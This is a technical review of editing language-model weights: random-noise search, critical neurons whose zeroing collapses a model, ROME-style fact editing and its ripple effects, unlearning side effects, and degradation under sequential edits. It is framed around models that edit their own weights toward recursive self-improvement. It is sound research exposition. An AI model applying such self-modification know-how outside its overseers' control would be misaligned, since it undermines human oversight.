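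A network, like a program, is much easier to copy than a cell, and changes to it are much easier to undo. With its improved method, the Venter team could build a complete genome in under three weeks, but it then had to move the genome into a cell and wait for colonies. The team therefore had only a few attempts at a whole design, while Schulte and colleagues could generate thousands of variants of a program and keep the rare one that fixed a bug.

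But fast tests tend to be narrow. Growth is a demanding test of a bacterium because everything the cell needs to divide has to work, whereas a benchmark of mathematics problems doesn't measure whether a model can still translate Finnish or refuse a dangerous request. The yeast experiments suggest how much a narrow test can miss, since four fifths of the genes seemed dispensable in a comfortable environment but nearly all of them mattered in at least one environment.

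Evolution and the Venter team also had no gradient. No one can calculate, from one cell that grows too slowly, how each of a million DNA letters should change to make it grow faster, so trial and error was the best method available. A network's developers can calculate how every weight should change to improve the network's performance. Direct edits to a network therefore have to compete with gradient-based training, which has no counterpart in biology.

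## Random changes and targeted damage in language models

Random noise is a useful baseline for weight editing because adding it requires no knowledge of the network. If a sizable share of random changes improve a model, an editor who knows something about the model should do better. Experiments in 2026 found that large language models tolerate a surprising amount of noise, and that some noisy copies outscore the original on particular tasks. But language models have a few weak points where changing a handful of values destroys nearly all of a model's abilities.

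### Guessing and checking

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, improved language models by blind guessing. They made thousands of copies of a trained model and added a different random number to every weight in every copy. In symbols,

```
θ′ = θ + σε
```

where θ is the list of original weights, ε is a list of independent draws from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the size of the noise, usually 0.001 to 0.003. They scored each copy on 200 practice problems, kept the 50 best, and had those 50 vote on every new problem. The method, which they call RandOpt, uses no gradients, and no copy builds on another.

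In Fisher's model of mutation, a random step in a space with billions of dimensions almost never helps unless it is tiny. Gan and Isola found that the effect of random changes on a language model depends on its size. They made 500 noisy copies of each of several of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models and counted the copies that did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the share rose from 0% for the model with half a billion weights to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%.

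Larger models tolerate noise better, which explains part of this increase. A copy with unchanged ability would tie with or beat the original slightly more than half the time by luck, so a share of 60% mainly shows that the noise did little harm. But the share of copies that beat the original by at least 5% also grew with model size, which is harder to explain by tolerance alone. One explanation Gan and Isola consider is that only a few directions matter much for any one task. A random change then has a reasonable chance of helping, as it does in Fisher's model when there are few dimensions.

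The researchers tested 500 noisy copies on seven tasks, from mathematics to chemistry, and found that the improved copies were specialists. Copies that did well on one task often did badly on others, especially in larger models. A likely reason is that a trained model's weights are a compromise between many kinds of text, so changing them slightly favours some tasks over others. A toy experiment supports this explanation. When a small network had learned to continue many types of curve, its noisy copies specialised in particular types. A network that had learned only straight lines was already so good at them that adding noise did not improve it, and adding noise to an untrained network did not produce useful copies either.

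Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with established methods of further training, giving each the same amount of computation. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods, use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely. Evolution strategies (ES), like RandOpt, adds random noise to copies of the model, but it combines all the copies' scores into a single update to the weights and repeats this many times. The table shows accuracy in percent for the Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights.

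| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | ES | RandOpt, 50 votes | ES, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| USPTO (types of chemical reaction) | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |

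RandOpt scored higher than both gradient-based methods on the three mathematics tasks and lower on chemistry. But it used 50 models for every answer, while PPO and GRPO used one. When ES also used 50 votes, RandOpt's advantage on Countdown and GSM8K disappeared.

Some of the gains were also superficial. On GSM8K, with a strict answer checker, 19.0 points of RandOpt's improvement came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. GRPO's gains were a similar mixture, so this caution applies to the benchmark as much as to RandOpt.

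### One copy instead of fifty

An editor that rewrites a network ends up with one set of weights, so the gains of single copies matter more here than the gains from voting. On GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, voting among 50 copies raised accuracy from 58.8% to 76.4%, but the best single copy reached only 67.9%. Gan and Isola compressed the 50 copies into one model that scored 74.9%, but they had to train it on the copies' answers.

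*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains. The best of 1,000 noisy copies of the same model scored 66.1% on held-out GSM8K problems, compared with 61.5% for the original in the paper's tests. The half-billion-weight model gained almost nothing. On MATH-500, the chosen copies of the 1.5-billion-weight model averaged 39.8%, slightly below the original's 41.0%.

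Picking the highest-scoring of many copies also favors lucky ones. With 200 problems and a true accuracy of 70%, chance gives each copy's score a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. If 1,000 equally good copies had independent luck, the winner would on average score about 10 points above its true accuracy. The real gap is smaller because the copies answer the same problems and mostly agree. Cendra and colleagues still saw the effect when they ranked 200 altered copies by their scores on the selection problems. Over most of the range, copies with higher scores also did better on the held-out test, but near the top, the selection score rose from 80% to 88% while held-out accuracy stayed at about 68%.

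They also tried a search that fitted a statistical model to the scores so far and used it to choose the next change. On most tasks, 200 of these trials did as well as 1,000 random ones. With the 3-billion-weight model, one run found a copy that scored 34.5% on Countdown, compared with 15.5% for the original and an average of 19.7% over ten runs. Later runs never found that region of weights. So a much better model can be close to the original and still be very hard to find.

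Blind search also takes a lot of compute. Testing 5,000 copies on 200 problems each requires a million written solutions. Fan and colleagues allowed their self-editing model only 20 batches of runs, so it could not have relied on luck as much.

### The same gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains from noise and voting, then got them without changing the network's existing weights. Before a language model picks a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The team gave each version of the model its own fixed list of random numbers, one per token, to add to these scores. One version might slightly favour "so" over "thus" in everything it wrote. The team then selected the best versions and combined their answers by voting, as before.

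This raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, whereas noise in all 7 billion of the open model's weights raised it to 74.7%. When Dufour and colleagues used the original study's settings and gave both methods the same number of tries, they found no significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method was better in three of the other six. Noise in just one component of OLMo's first layer also recovered at least 85% of the gain on Countdown.

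Selecting noisy copies added little for strong models. Voting over ordinary random samples from the unchanged OLMo model gave 92.1% on Countdown, about the same as the 91.7% from 50 selected noisy copies. Selection helped more with weaker models, whose samples are often wrong.

In a smaller experiment that bears directly on editing, the team averaged the weights of the good copies to make a single network, called a "model soup". The soup scored 68.4% on Countdown, against 66.6% for the original, and did slightly worse than the original on MATH-500. Averaging 50 independent sets of noise shrinks the noise about sevenfold, so little is left unless the good copies share a useful direction, and apparently they share very little. The vote worked because the copies made different mistakes, an advantage that is lost when they are merged into one network.

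Dufour and colleagues argue that small weight changes act mostly by shifting the token scores in proportion to the change. This approximation reproduced 90% of the changes in token choice at σ = 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured how common improving copies are at σ = 0.005, where the noise probably has more complicated effects. Dufour and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out better models nearby, and the experiments stopped at 7 billion weights. The fixed numbers added to the token scores are biases, which are also weights, so the rebuttal shows that a far smaller random edit is enough for the same gains, as long as there is still a vote.

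### A test on eighteen models

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested single noisy copies of 18 models from seven families. For each model they made 300 copies at each of several noise sizes, picked the 20 that did best on 32 problems, and tested those 20 copies on 64 others. A copy counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original by at least 10 points on the new problems. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models.

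Experts made up 87% of the retested copies in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, but only 12% in Qwen3.6-27B, the largest model, and at most 3% in ten of the 18 models. Larger models may have less room to improve on such easy problems. A gain of 10 points on 64 problems is only six or seven extra correct answers, so chance may also explain the few experts found in some models.

The search did much worse on nine other behaviours, such as copying the input, answering in French or talking like a pirate. It found experts in only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour, and none for French or pirate speech. Gröger and colleagues think success depends on how wide the target is. To measure the width, they trained a small add-on for each behaviour that adds one constant vector per layer to the hidden state, then rotated the vectors away from their trained directions. The vectors typically kept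 at least half of their effect when rotated by up to 50 degrees. Random noise produced experts in 17% of the combinations with the widest targets and in none of those with the narrowest.

A margin of 50 degrees is generous for an editor with some idea of the right direction, whereas a random direction is nearly always about 90 degrees off. Even a rough guess based on evidence could therefore produce behaviours that random noise will almost never produce.

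The evidence supports a weaker form of the claim that good models lie close together. Modest noise produces single copies that do better than the original on new problems, but only in some models and mostly on tasks the original could already do. Evidence also suggests that good settings are connected. When Gröger and colleagues trained the same behaviour twice from different starting points and tested vectors on the straight line between the two results, even the worst vector typically kept 99% of the effect. However, the largest gains in the original study required a vote among copies, and part of those gains came from formatting. It is still unclear how far random search can take a model beyond what it could already do.

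### Three neurons out of a billion

Noise spreads its changes over all the weights, so each weight receives only a tiny share of the total change. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, instead looked for the smallest change that would ruin a model. They set individual neurons to zero, where a neuron is a single number that the network computes on the way to its output. Zeroing three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons they counted in Qwen2.5-72B was enough to ruin the model.

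The damage raised Qwen2.5-72B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 10 to about 22,400. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model does about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The model's scores on seven benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and programming, all fell to zero.

The team found such sets, of 3 to 45 neurons, in all 21 models they tested, but some of the collapses were much milder than others. Perplexity rose by 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B, though the paper's abstract seems to attribute that figure to the 72-billion-weight model. In Qwen2.5-32B, zeroing 45 neurons raised perplexity only from 7 to about 100.

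Most of the critical neurons are outputs of the MLP block's output matrix, a natural place for a rank-one edit. Zeroing one of these outputs has the same effect as zeroing a row of the matrix, so the same damage can be done by editing the weights directly. Zeroing neurons at random is much safer. When the team zeroed up to 1,000 random neurons in models of this size, perplexity rose only gradually. A random set of 1,000 has about a three-in-a-million chance of including any of the three critical neurons in Qwen2.5-72B.

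The critical neurons also compensate for one another's loss. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has four of them, zeroing any three raised perplexity from 18 to at most 25, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Synthetic lethal gene pairs behave similarly, in that a cell can survive losing either gene but not both.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured how often random damage is catastrophic. They stored the main matrices of OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights, as eight-bit numbers and simulated memory faults by flipping random bits. Each trial flipped about three in every 10,000 of those bits, or well over 100,000 in total. Perplexity passed 100 in 26 of the 500 trials (5.2%), reaching 6,442 in the worst case. In most of the other trials, it stayed close to normal.

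The 5.2% figure applies to one small model and one rate of damage, so it is not a general failure rate for weight edits. Bit flips can also be drastic, since flipping the leading bit can move a weight by half of its range. Liu and Chen traced representative failures and found that a single flipped bit could reproduce the collapse. The affected weights all multiplied the same input channel, whose value reached about 6 while neighbouring channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight changes the output by the size of the error times the input, so the same error changes the output 30 times as much on an input of 6 as on an input of 0.2.

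### Why a few values matter so much

Researchers call such extreme values massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B they appear suddenly in one layer. Unusually large weights in that layer's normalisation step and MLP block point in the same direction and together amplify the first token of the text. Later layers pass the huge values along.

These values hardly vary from one text to another. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes them as hidden parameters of the model, constants that later layers can use. They usually occur on the same tokens as attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. A common explanation for sinks is that the shares of attention always add up to one, so when no token is relevant to a part of the network, its attention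 must still go somewhere, and the first token is always available.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) traces the size of massive activations to training. When many later tokens attend to a sink, it receives training signals from all of them. The normalisation step divides a hidden state by its overall size, so a very large hidden state weakens the signal that passes back through it, which helps keep training stable. When the researchers reduced the combined signal in another way, massive activations became much smaller but the attention sinks remained.

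If this is right, the concentration is largely a side effect of the architecture and training. The three neurons probably help to maintain a reference value that the rest of the network learned to rely on, and they don't themselves contain the model's knowledge of subjects like chemistry or French. Without that value, everything downstream goes wrong at once.

Some individual weights are as critical as these neurons. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed a few "super weights", which produce extreme activations, in the 7-billion-weight model OLMo-7B. Perplexity rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. Accuracy on an easy multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because picking the most likely of four given answers requires much less than writing text. Anyone who used only that test would have badly underestimated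 the damage.

A weight's size is a poor predictor of whether it is critical. In five other models, zeroing the largest weights had no measurable effect. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models do not need the exact values of most weights, so many weights can share one value. It suggests that a super weight matters because it is the most extreme weight in its matrix, whatever its exact value.

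Training only the critical weights also proved a poor way to improve a model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of a 1-billion-weight OLMo model, between 100 and 8,192 of them, accuracy on the science test fell from 61% to the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix raised it to 64%. Low-rank training, which makes many small, coordinated changes across entire attention matrices, raised it to 67%.

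### Avoiding the fatal directions

An editor can find much of what is dangerous to change by first running the model on ordinary text. In the 1-billion-weight OLMo model, the same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples, and the list stopped changing after about 100. Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons regardless of the text's language or subject, and found them again after fine-tuning. The Venter team had to redo its map of essential genes after each major change to the cell, but a map of these weights and neurons seems to stay accurate, at least through ordinary training.

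With such a map, the editor can adjust a planned edit without computing a gradient. A rank-one edit adds abᵀ to a matrix, where a is the output direction and b is the input pattern. For an input x, it changes the output by a(b·x). If one entry of x is about 6 and the others are about 0.2, the matching entry of b has 30 times as much influence as any other entry of the same size. Setting that entry to zero stops the edit from acting through the extreme channel and leaves the rest of the edit unchanged. Setting entries of a to zero likewise protects critical outputs.

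Researchers can also make the model itself less fragile. Liu and Chen rotated the inputs and weights in matching ways, which spread the extreme channel's influence over many ordinary ones without changing the function each matrix computed, apart from rounding. Ideally, a value of 6 spread evenly over 768 channels becomes about 0.2 in each. The rotated models they tested had no catastrophic failures in 1,000 trials with random bit flips. The rotation increased the time to process a prompt by up to 14%.

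These precautions don't cover everything, since critical neurons can look harmless until several change together. But such a collapse is obvious within a few sentences of output, and an editor with a backup loses only one attempt. Edits that leave a model fluent but weaken an ability nobody tested are much harder to catch. Many of Gan and Isola's specialists, for example, did better on the task used to select them but worse on others.

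## Changing one fact and what changes with it

An editor who knows which weights are dangerous to change still has to work out how to make a particular improvement. Most of what researchers know about precise edits comes from changing facts, which are easy to state and check and have known connections to other facts. After an edit, a researcher can test whether the facts that depend on the edited one changed too, and whether anything changed that should have stayed the same.

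### A matrix as a store of facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which many current methods build on. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle".

To find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls such facts, the researchers ran it three times on each of 1,000 prompts. In the normal run, the model gave the correct word an average probability of 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject's tokens in the second run cut this to 8.5%. The third run kept the noise but restored a small part of the network's internal state to its normal value. If the probability of the correct word rose again, that part had carried the information. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring the output of the MLP blocks in ten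 neighbouring middle layers raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the attention blocks.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated the output matrix W of a middle MLP block as a lookup table. The intermediate numbers at the subject's last token form a key, k, that identifies the subject. The matrix's output, v = Wk, is a value that carries what the model has learned about that subject. A single matrix stores many such pairs, each approximately.

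To store a new fact, ROME needs a key k\* and a value v\*. It computes the key by running the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the intermediate activations. It finds the value by using gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model answer with the new object, say Paris, without changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The weights stay fixed during this search. ROME then computes the weight edit in closed form, but because v\* comes from gradient descent, an editor limited to forward passes would need another way to find it.

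The last step is to change W so that k\* produces v\* while the other pairs move as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values, and assume that training has left W as the matrix that makes WK as close as possible to V in squared error. Then

```
W C = V Kᵀ,   where C = K Kᵀ
```

C measures how strongly each pair of intermediate numbers occurs together, and the team estimated it from Wikipedia text. The new matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error but also satisfy Ŵk\* = v\*. Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising under a condition, add an unknown vector Λ:

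```
Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ
```

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes VKᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C, and then using the condition Ŵk\* = v\* to find Λ, gives the edit:

```
Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,   Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)
```

This is a rank-one edit with output direction Λ and input pattern C⁻¹k\*. The numerator is the difference between the output the editor wants and the matrix's current output.

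Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. They also asked about neighbouring subjects that shared the old answer and should have kept it. The model preferred the correct answer for 75.4% of these, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer on the same statements also changed every target fact, but it caused more unwanted changes, and the model then preferred the correct answer for only 40.4% of neighbouring subjects.

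### How far an edit spreads

The same algebra gives the exact side effect on any other key k that passes through the edited matrix:

```
(Ŵ − W) k = Λ (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k)
```

For k\* itself, the bracket is k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. Dividing one by the other gives the side effect as a fraction of the intended change.

Suppose C is the identity matrix, k\* is (1, 0) and another subject has the key (0.6, 0.8). The two brackets are 0.6 and 1, so an edit that moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris also moves the output for the other subject 60% as far in the same direction. That may or may not be enough to change the model's answer about that subject. The output for a key of (0, 1), which is at right angles to k\*, does not change.

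C protects keys that are common in the sample text, but at a price. If (0.6, 0.8) is so common that C becomes the identity plus 9kkᵀ, the side effect on that key falls from 0.6 to about 0.09. But the key (0, 1), which did not move before, now moves by 0.64 of the intended change in the opposite direction. Protection of this kind shifts the damage towards inputs that are rare in the sample, so an editor who estimates C from encyclopedia articles may leave computer code exposed. (A later section gives a general bound on side effects.)

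### Too little change and too much

Researchers use "ripple effect" for two opposite problems. A *missing implication* is a fact that should change along with the edited one but does not. *Collateral damage* is a change in something that should have stayed the same. Making an edit spread further can reduce missing implications but increase collateral damage.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark with six criteria. The paper illustrates them with an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

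| Criterion | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is also Nicholas's sibling |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's |
| Compositionality II | Nicholas is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
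| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Preservation and relation specificity test for collateral damage, and the rest test for missing implications.

The team tested ROME and two other methods: MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND, which uses a second, trained network to turn gradients into edits. They counted only edits that succeeded on the target fact, and asked only questions whose underlying facts the model knew before the edit. Even so, average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Edits usually held when a question used an alias for the subject, but on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each type of compositionality and on relation specificity. Facts about popular subjects were particularly hard to change consistently. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation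 for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, probably because more facts depend on a popular subject.

The formula suggests why ROME misses implications. The edit acts when the subject's key appears at the edited layer, but a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince. The model may identify the founder only in a later layer, or in a form that doesn't match the key. Reversed facts have the same problem. Meng and colleagues point out that changing where the Space Needle is and changing which landmark Seattle is known for require separate edits. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) describes accuracy falling further as questions require more steps. A model that writes out its reasoning would normally name Prince before answering, which should let the edit act, but Cohen and colleagues allowed at most 20 tokens per answer.

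The most successful method put the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that", and left the weights unchanged. Its average score was more than 10 points higher than ROME's on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) and 29 points higher on LLaMA (7 billion). These models could already draw many of the implications, but the weight edit had not connected the new fact to that ability. Even with the fact in its prompt, GPT-3 scored between 31% and 69% on logical generalisation, and in a sample of its responses to such questions it declined to answer about half the time.

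In a sample of cases where ROME's edit to LLaMA failed to carry over to an implied fact, the model kept its original answer only 20.5% of the time. It gave an evasive reply such as "unknown" in 45% of cases, and a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest.

Those models are now old, but newer methods still have both problems. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured each problem for five editing methods on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed were updated correctly. Of the facts the model had known and should have kept, it got 64.7% wrong after the edit.

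This is far worse than the small loss on neighbouring subjects in CounterFact, probably mainly because the two benchmarks test different kinds of facts. CounterFact's neighbours are different subjects with different keys, while RippleEdits tests other facts about the same subject. Because the key identifies the subject, a question about Prince's mother uses nearly the same key as one about his siblings, so replacing the value affects both. Some of the damage may also have built up over successive edits, since the team's main experiments applied hundreds in sequence and a long run of edits can make a model collapse.

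### Predicting the damage

If side effects depend on how much two keys overlap, an editor should be able to estimate them before editing. In *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tested a simple method called CLaRE. They ran the model on each of two facts, took the hidden state at the subject's last token in one middle layer, and computed the cosine similarity between the two states.

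CLaRE was tested on three models, the largest with 8 billion weights, using 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact for each model. Its scores correlated strongly with how far the model's output for the other fact moved. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, ranged from 0.70 to 0.92 across five editing methods, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for an earlier method that compares gradients. CLaRE also needs only forward passes, so an editor without access to gradients could use it.

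The result fits the formula, since the side effect is exactly a cosine when C is the identity and the keys have equal length. But all five methods edit MLP matrices much as ROME does, so CLaRE may do less well on other kinds of edit. The researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of output shifts, which are easier to rank than typical pairs, most of which may differ very little. A large shift in output is also not necessarily harmful, and CLaRE does not distinguish welcome implications from collateral damage.

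Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how the damage from unlearning spreads from one topic to others. Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, in this case knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Most unlearning methods use fine-tuning rather than closed-form edits, but they raise the same question about side effects. The team took 584 topics from an existing test of hazardous knowledge, found Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from each, and generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions.

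They gave these questions to versions of Llama3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had treated with eight unlearning methods. All eight methods reduced accuracy most on questions close to the target topics and less on questions further away. With ELM, accuracy rose smoothly with distance, whereas TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. Earlier evaluations reported minimal harm from these methods because their general-knowledge test did not measure distance from the target.

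Accuracy also fell much more on the original hazardous-knowledge questions than on new questions about the same or closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. A single intervention can therefore leave much of the targeted knowledge in place and still reduce accuracy on distant topics.

The pattern of damage was nearly the same in different models. This is encouraging, given that Gonzalez Somermeyer and colleagues had found that closely related fluorescent proteins differ greatly in how many mutations they tolerate. An editor might be able to learn a method's typical side effects on a small, cheap model and expect similar ones in a larger model. But the evidence comes from only two unlearning methods and a few models. The team tested ELM on four models and RMU on two, and one of the four, Zephyr, is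 a fine-tuned version of another, Mistral.

In their work on CLaRE, Baser and colleagues found that an edit can also affect unrelated facts. This is consistent with the *RippleBench* curves, which are averages. Damage can decline with distance on average even if an edit to a political fact occasionally changes an answer about music because the two happen to have similar hidden states.

### Planning a whole neighbourhood

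Huang and colleagues try to prevent both problems by choosing the new values for a group of related facts together. They have a geometric reason for this. If one matrix has to map key k₁ to value v₁ and key k₂ to value v₂, then

```
Ŵ (k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂
```

If two keys are 0.1 apart and their values are 5 apart, the matrix has to stretch the difference between the keys fifty-fold. It will then also stretch any other input with a component in the same direction.

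The JNO method starts with a list of facts that should change and facts that should not. It then searches for values that produce the right new answers, while penalizing large changes to facts whose keys resemble those of facts to preserve. It also penalizes assigning distant values to facts with similar keys. Before changing any weights, JNO checks whether the planned values would produce the intended answers and abandons the edit if too many would not.

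The table compares JNO with ROME and with SAKE, one of the strongest earlier methods, after 839 requested edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. Scores are percentages, and abandoned edits count against JNO.

| | ROME | SAKE | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 96.3 | 99.1 | 96.2 |
| Logical generalisation | 53.8 | 62.5 | 72.1 |
| Subject aliasing | 58.2 | 66.4 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity | 36.1 | 58.7 | 72.4 |

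JNO scored lower on the edited facts mostly because it abandoned 3.7% of the edits. Without the check, it still did better than SAKE on the other three measures. Removing the penalty that protects other facts lowered relation specificity by 16.3 points, and removing the penalty that coordinates related facts lowered logical generalisation by 10.9 points. So an editor can reduce both problems at once, though more than a quarter of the answers on each of these three measures were still wrong.

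The gains depend on knowing in advance what should change. For facts, the team could generate most of the list of needed changes from logical rules, such as the rule that siblings share a mother. An editor trying to improve a skill would have no comparable list.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that choosing the layer where a model stores a fact does not make editing that fact more successful. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J with the noise-and-restore method, then tried editing each one at nine different layers. Tracing pointed to different layers for different facts, and many were outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. Even so, at every layer they tested except the last, ROME moved the probability of the new answer, on average, more than 96% of the way from its old value to 1.

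The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation when the researchers measured success on reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects, or used other editing methods to erase or strengthen facts. These further experiments help address the objection that edits which nearly always succeed leave little variation for tracing to explain.

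They suggest this happens because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A strong enough addition to the hidden state in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. That conjecture fits this result better than the idea that each fact has its own place.

Tracing can still help narrow down where to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested it on models that fill in blanks throughout a text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and trial edits both pointed to the subject's last token, and edits at later tokens worked much less well. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so the researchers chose layers by testing edits. A model editing its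 own weights could likewise use interpretability to find a promising region, then use forward passes to test edits within it.

### From facts to skills

Fact edits are only a rough guide to edits that aim to improve a skill. Meng and colleagues did not study logical or numerical knowledge, and Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other forms of knowledge. Skills are also harder to edit because ROME can calculate v\* from a fact's known correct answer, while a habit such as checking a calculation has no single correct next word. The editor must therefore base the edit on other evidence, such as the hidden-state comparisons available to Fan and colleagues' model.

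A skill edit partly depends on overlap between keys, which causes much of the collateral damage from fact edits. An edit that makes a model check its calculations should act on many different problems. If it fails to spread, the failure will be visible in the model's score on held-out problems, whereas a fact edit can succeed every time on its own prompt and still miss most of the fact's implications. Collateral damage is as easy to overlook as with fact edits, and it may be more widespread, since an input pattern common to many mathematics problems probably occurs in other tasks too.

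Skill edits may be able to make up for this by being smaller. The side effect on another key is proportional to Λ, and overturning a fact takes a large Λ. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true answers in CounterFact an average probability 4.8 percentage points higher than the false ones. After editing with ROME, the false answers were 97.9 points higher. These edits also contradict much of what the model learned in training. Raising accuracy on mathematics by a few points need not contradict anything the model learned, and might take a much smaller change.

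The length of the output also matters. Park and Jo found that edits to their diffusion models worked for one-token answers but became much less reliable as answers grew longer. The search for v\* had considered only a completely blank answer, but the model also had to continue from partly filled ones. Including those intermediate states in the search restored much of the performance. A solution to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of tokens, and an edit affects every one of them, partly through its effects on earlier tokens. An editor therefore needs to test a skill edit on complete solutions, which takes far more computation than checking a single word.

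## Thousands of edits in a row

Recursive self-improvement would probably take many edits, so it matters whether the damage from each edit accumulates. Researchers have studied this mainly by editing facts, because benchmarks supply thousands of them and a program can insert them one after another.

Papers from 2024 found that a model edited often enough lost the new facts, the facts it should have kept, and much of its general command of language, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how soon this happens. It combined scores for the new answers, reworded prompts and neighbouring facts, and counted a model as collapsed once the combined score fell to 60 or below. With MEMIT, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights collapsed within 400 edits, while GPT-J lasted about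 1,600.

However, when MEMIT computes 10,000 edits jointly and applies them all at once, the model keeps working. The network can evidently hold that many changes, so the damage must come from making them one at a time.

### How edits feed on each other

The norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and it measures the matrix's overall size. A ROME-style edit replaces the matrix's output for one key k, v_old, with a new output, v_new. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, the norm changes by an exact amount:

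```
‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²
```

The edit replaces the matrix's old output along k with a new one and changes nothing else. The matrix's norm therefore grows whenever the new output is longer than the old one.

In the norm-anchor study, Liu and colleagues found that the outputs v_old and v_new both get longer as the matrix grows, but v_new lengthens faster. The editor computes v_new by adding a correction to v_old, so v_new includes whatever growth earlier edits caused. Each edit then multiplies the squared norm by a roughly constant factor, and the measured norms did grow almost exponentially. If the factor were 1.005, a thousand edits would make the norm about 12 times as large.

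The team also ran 1,000 unedited facts through the model. By the 500th edit, the internal activations for these facts had moved far from their original range, so later layers received inputs unlike those they were trained on. The next edit takes its key and target from this altered model, which makes the edit less accurate as well as larger.

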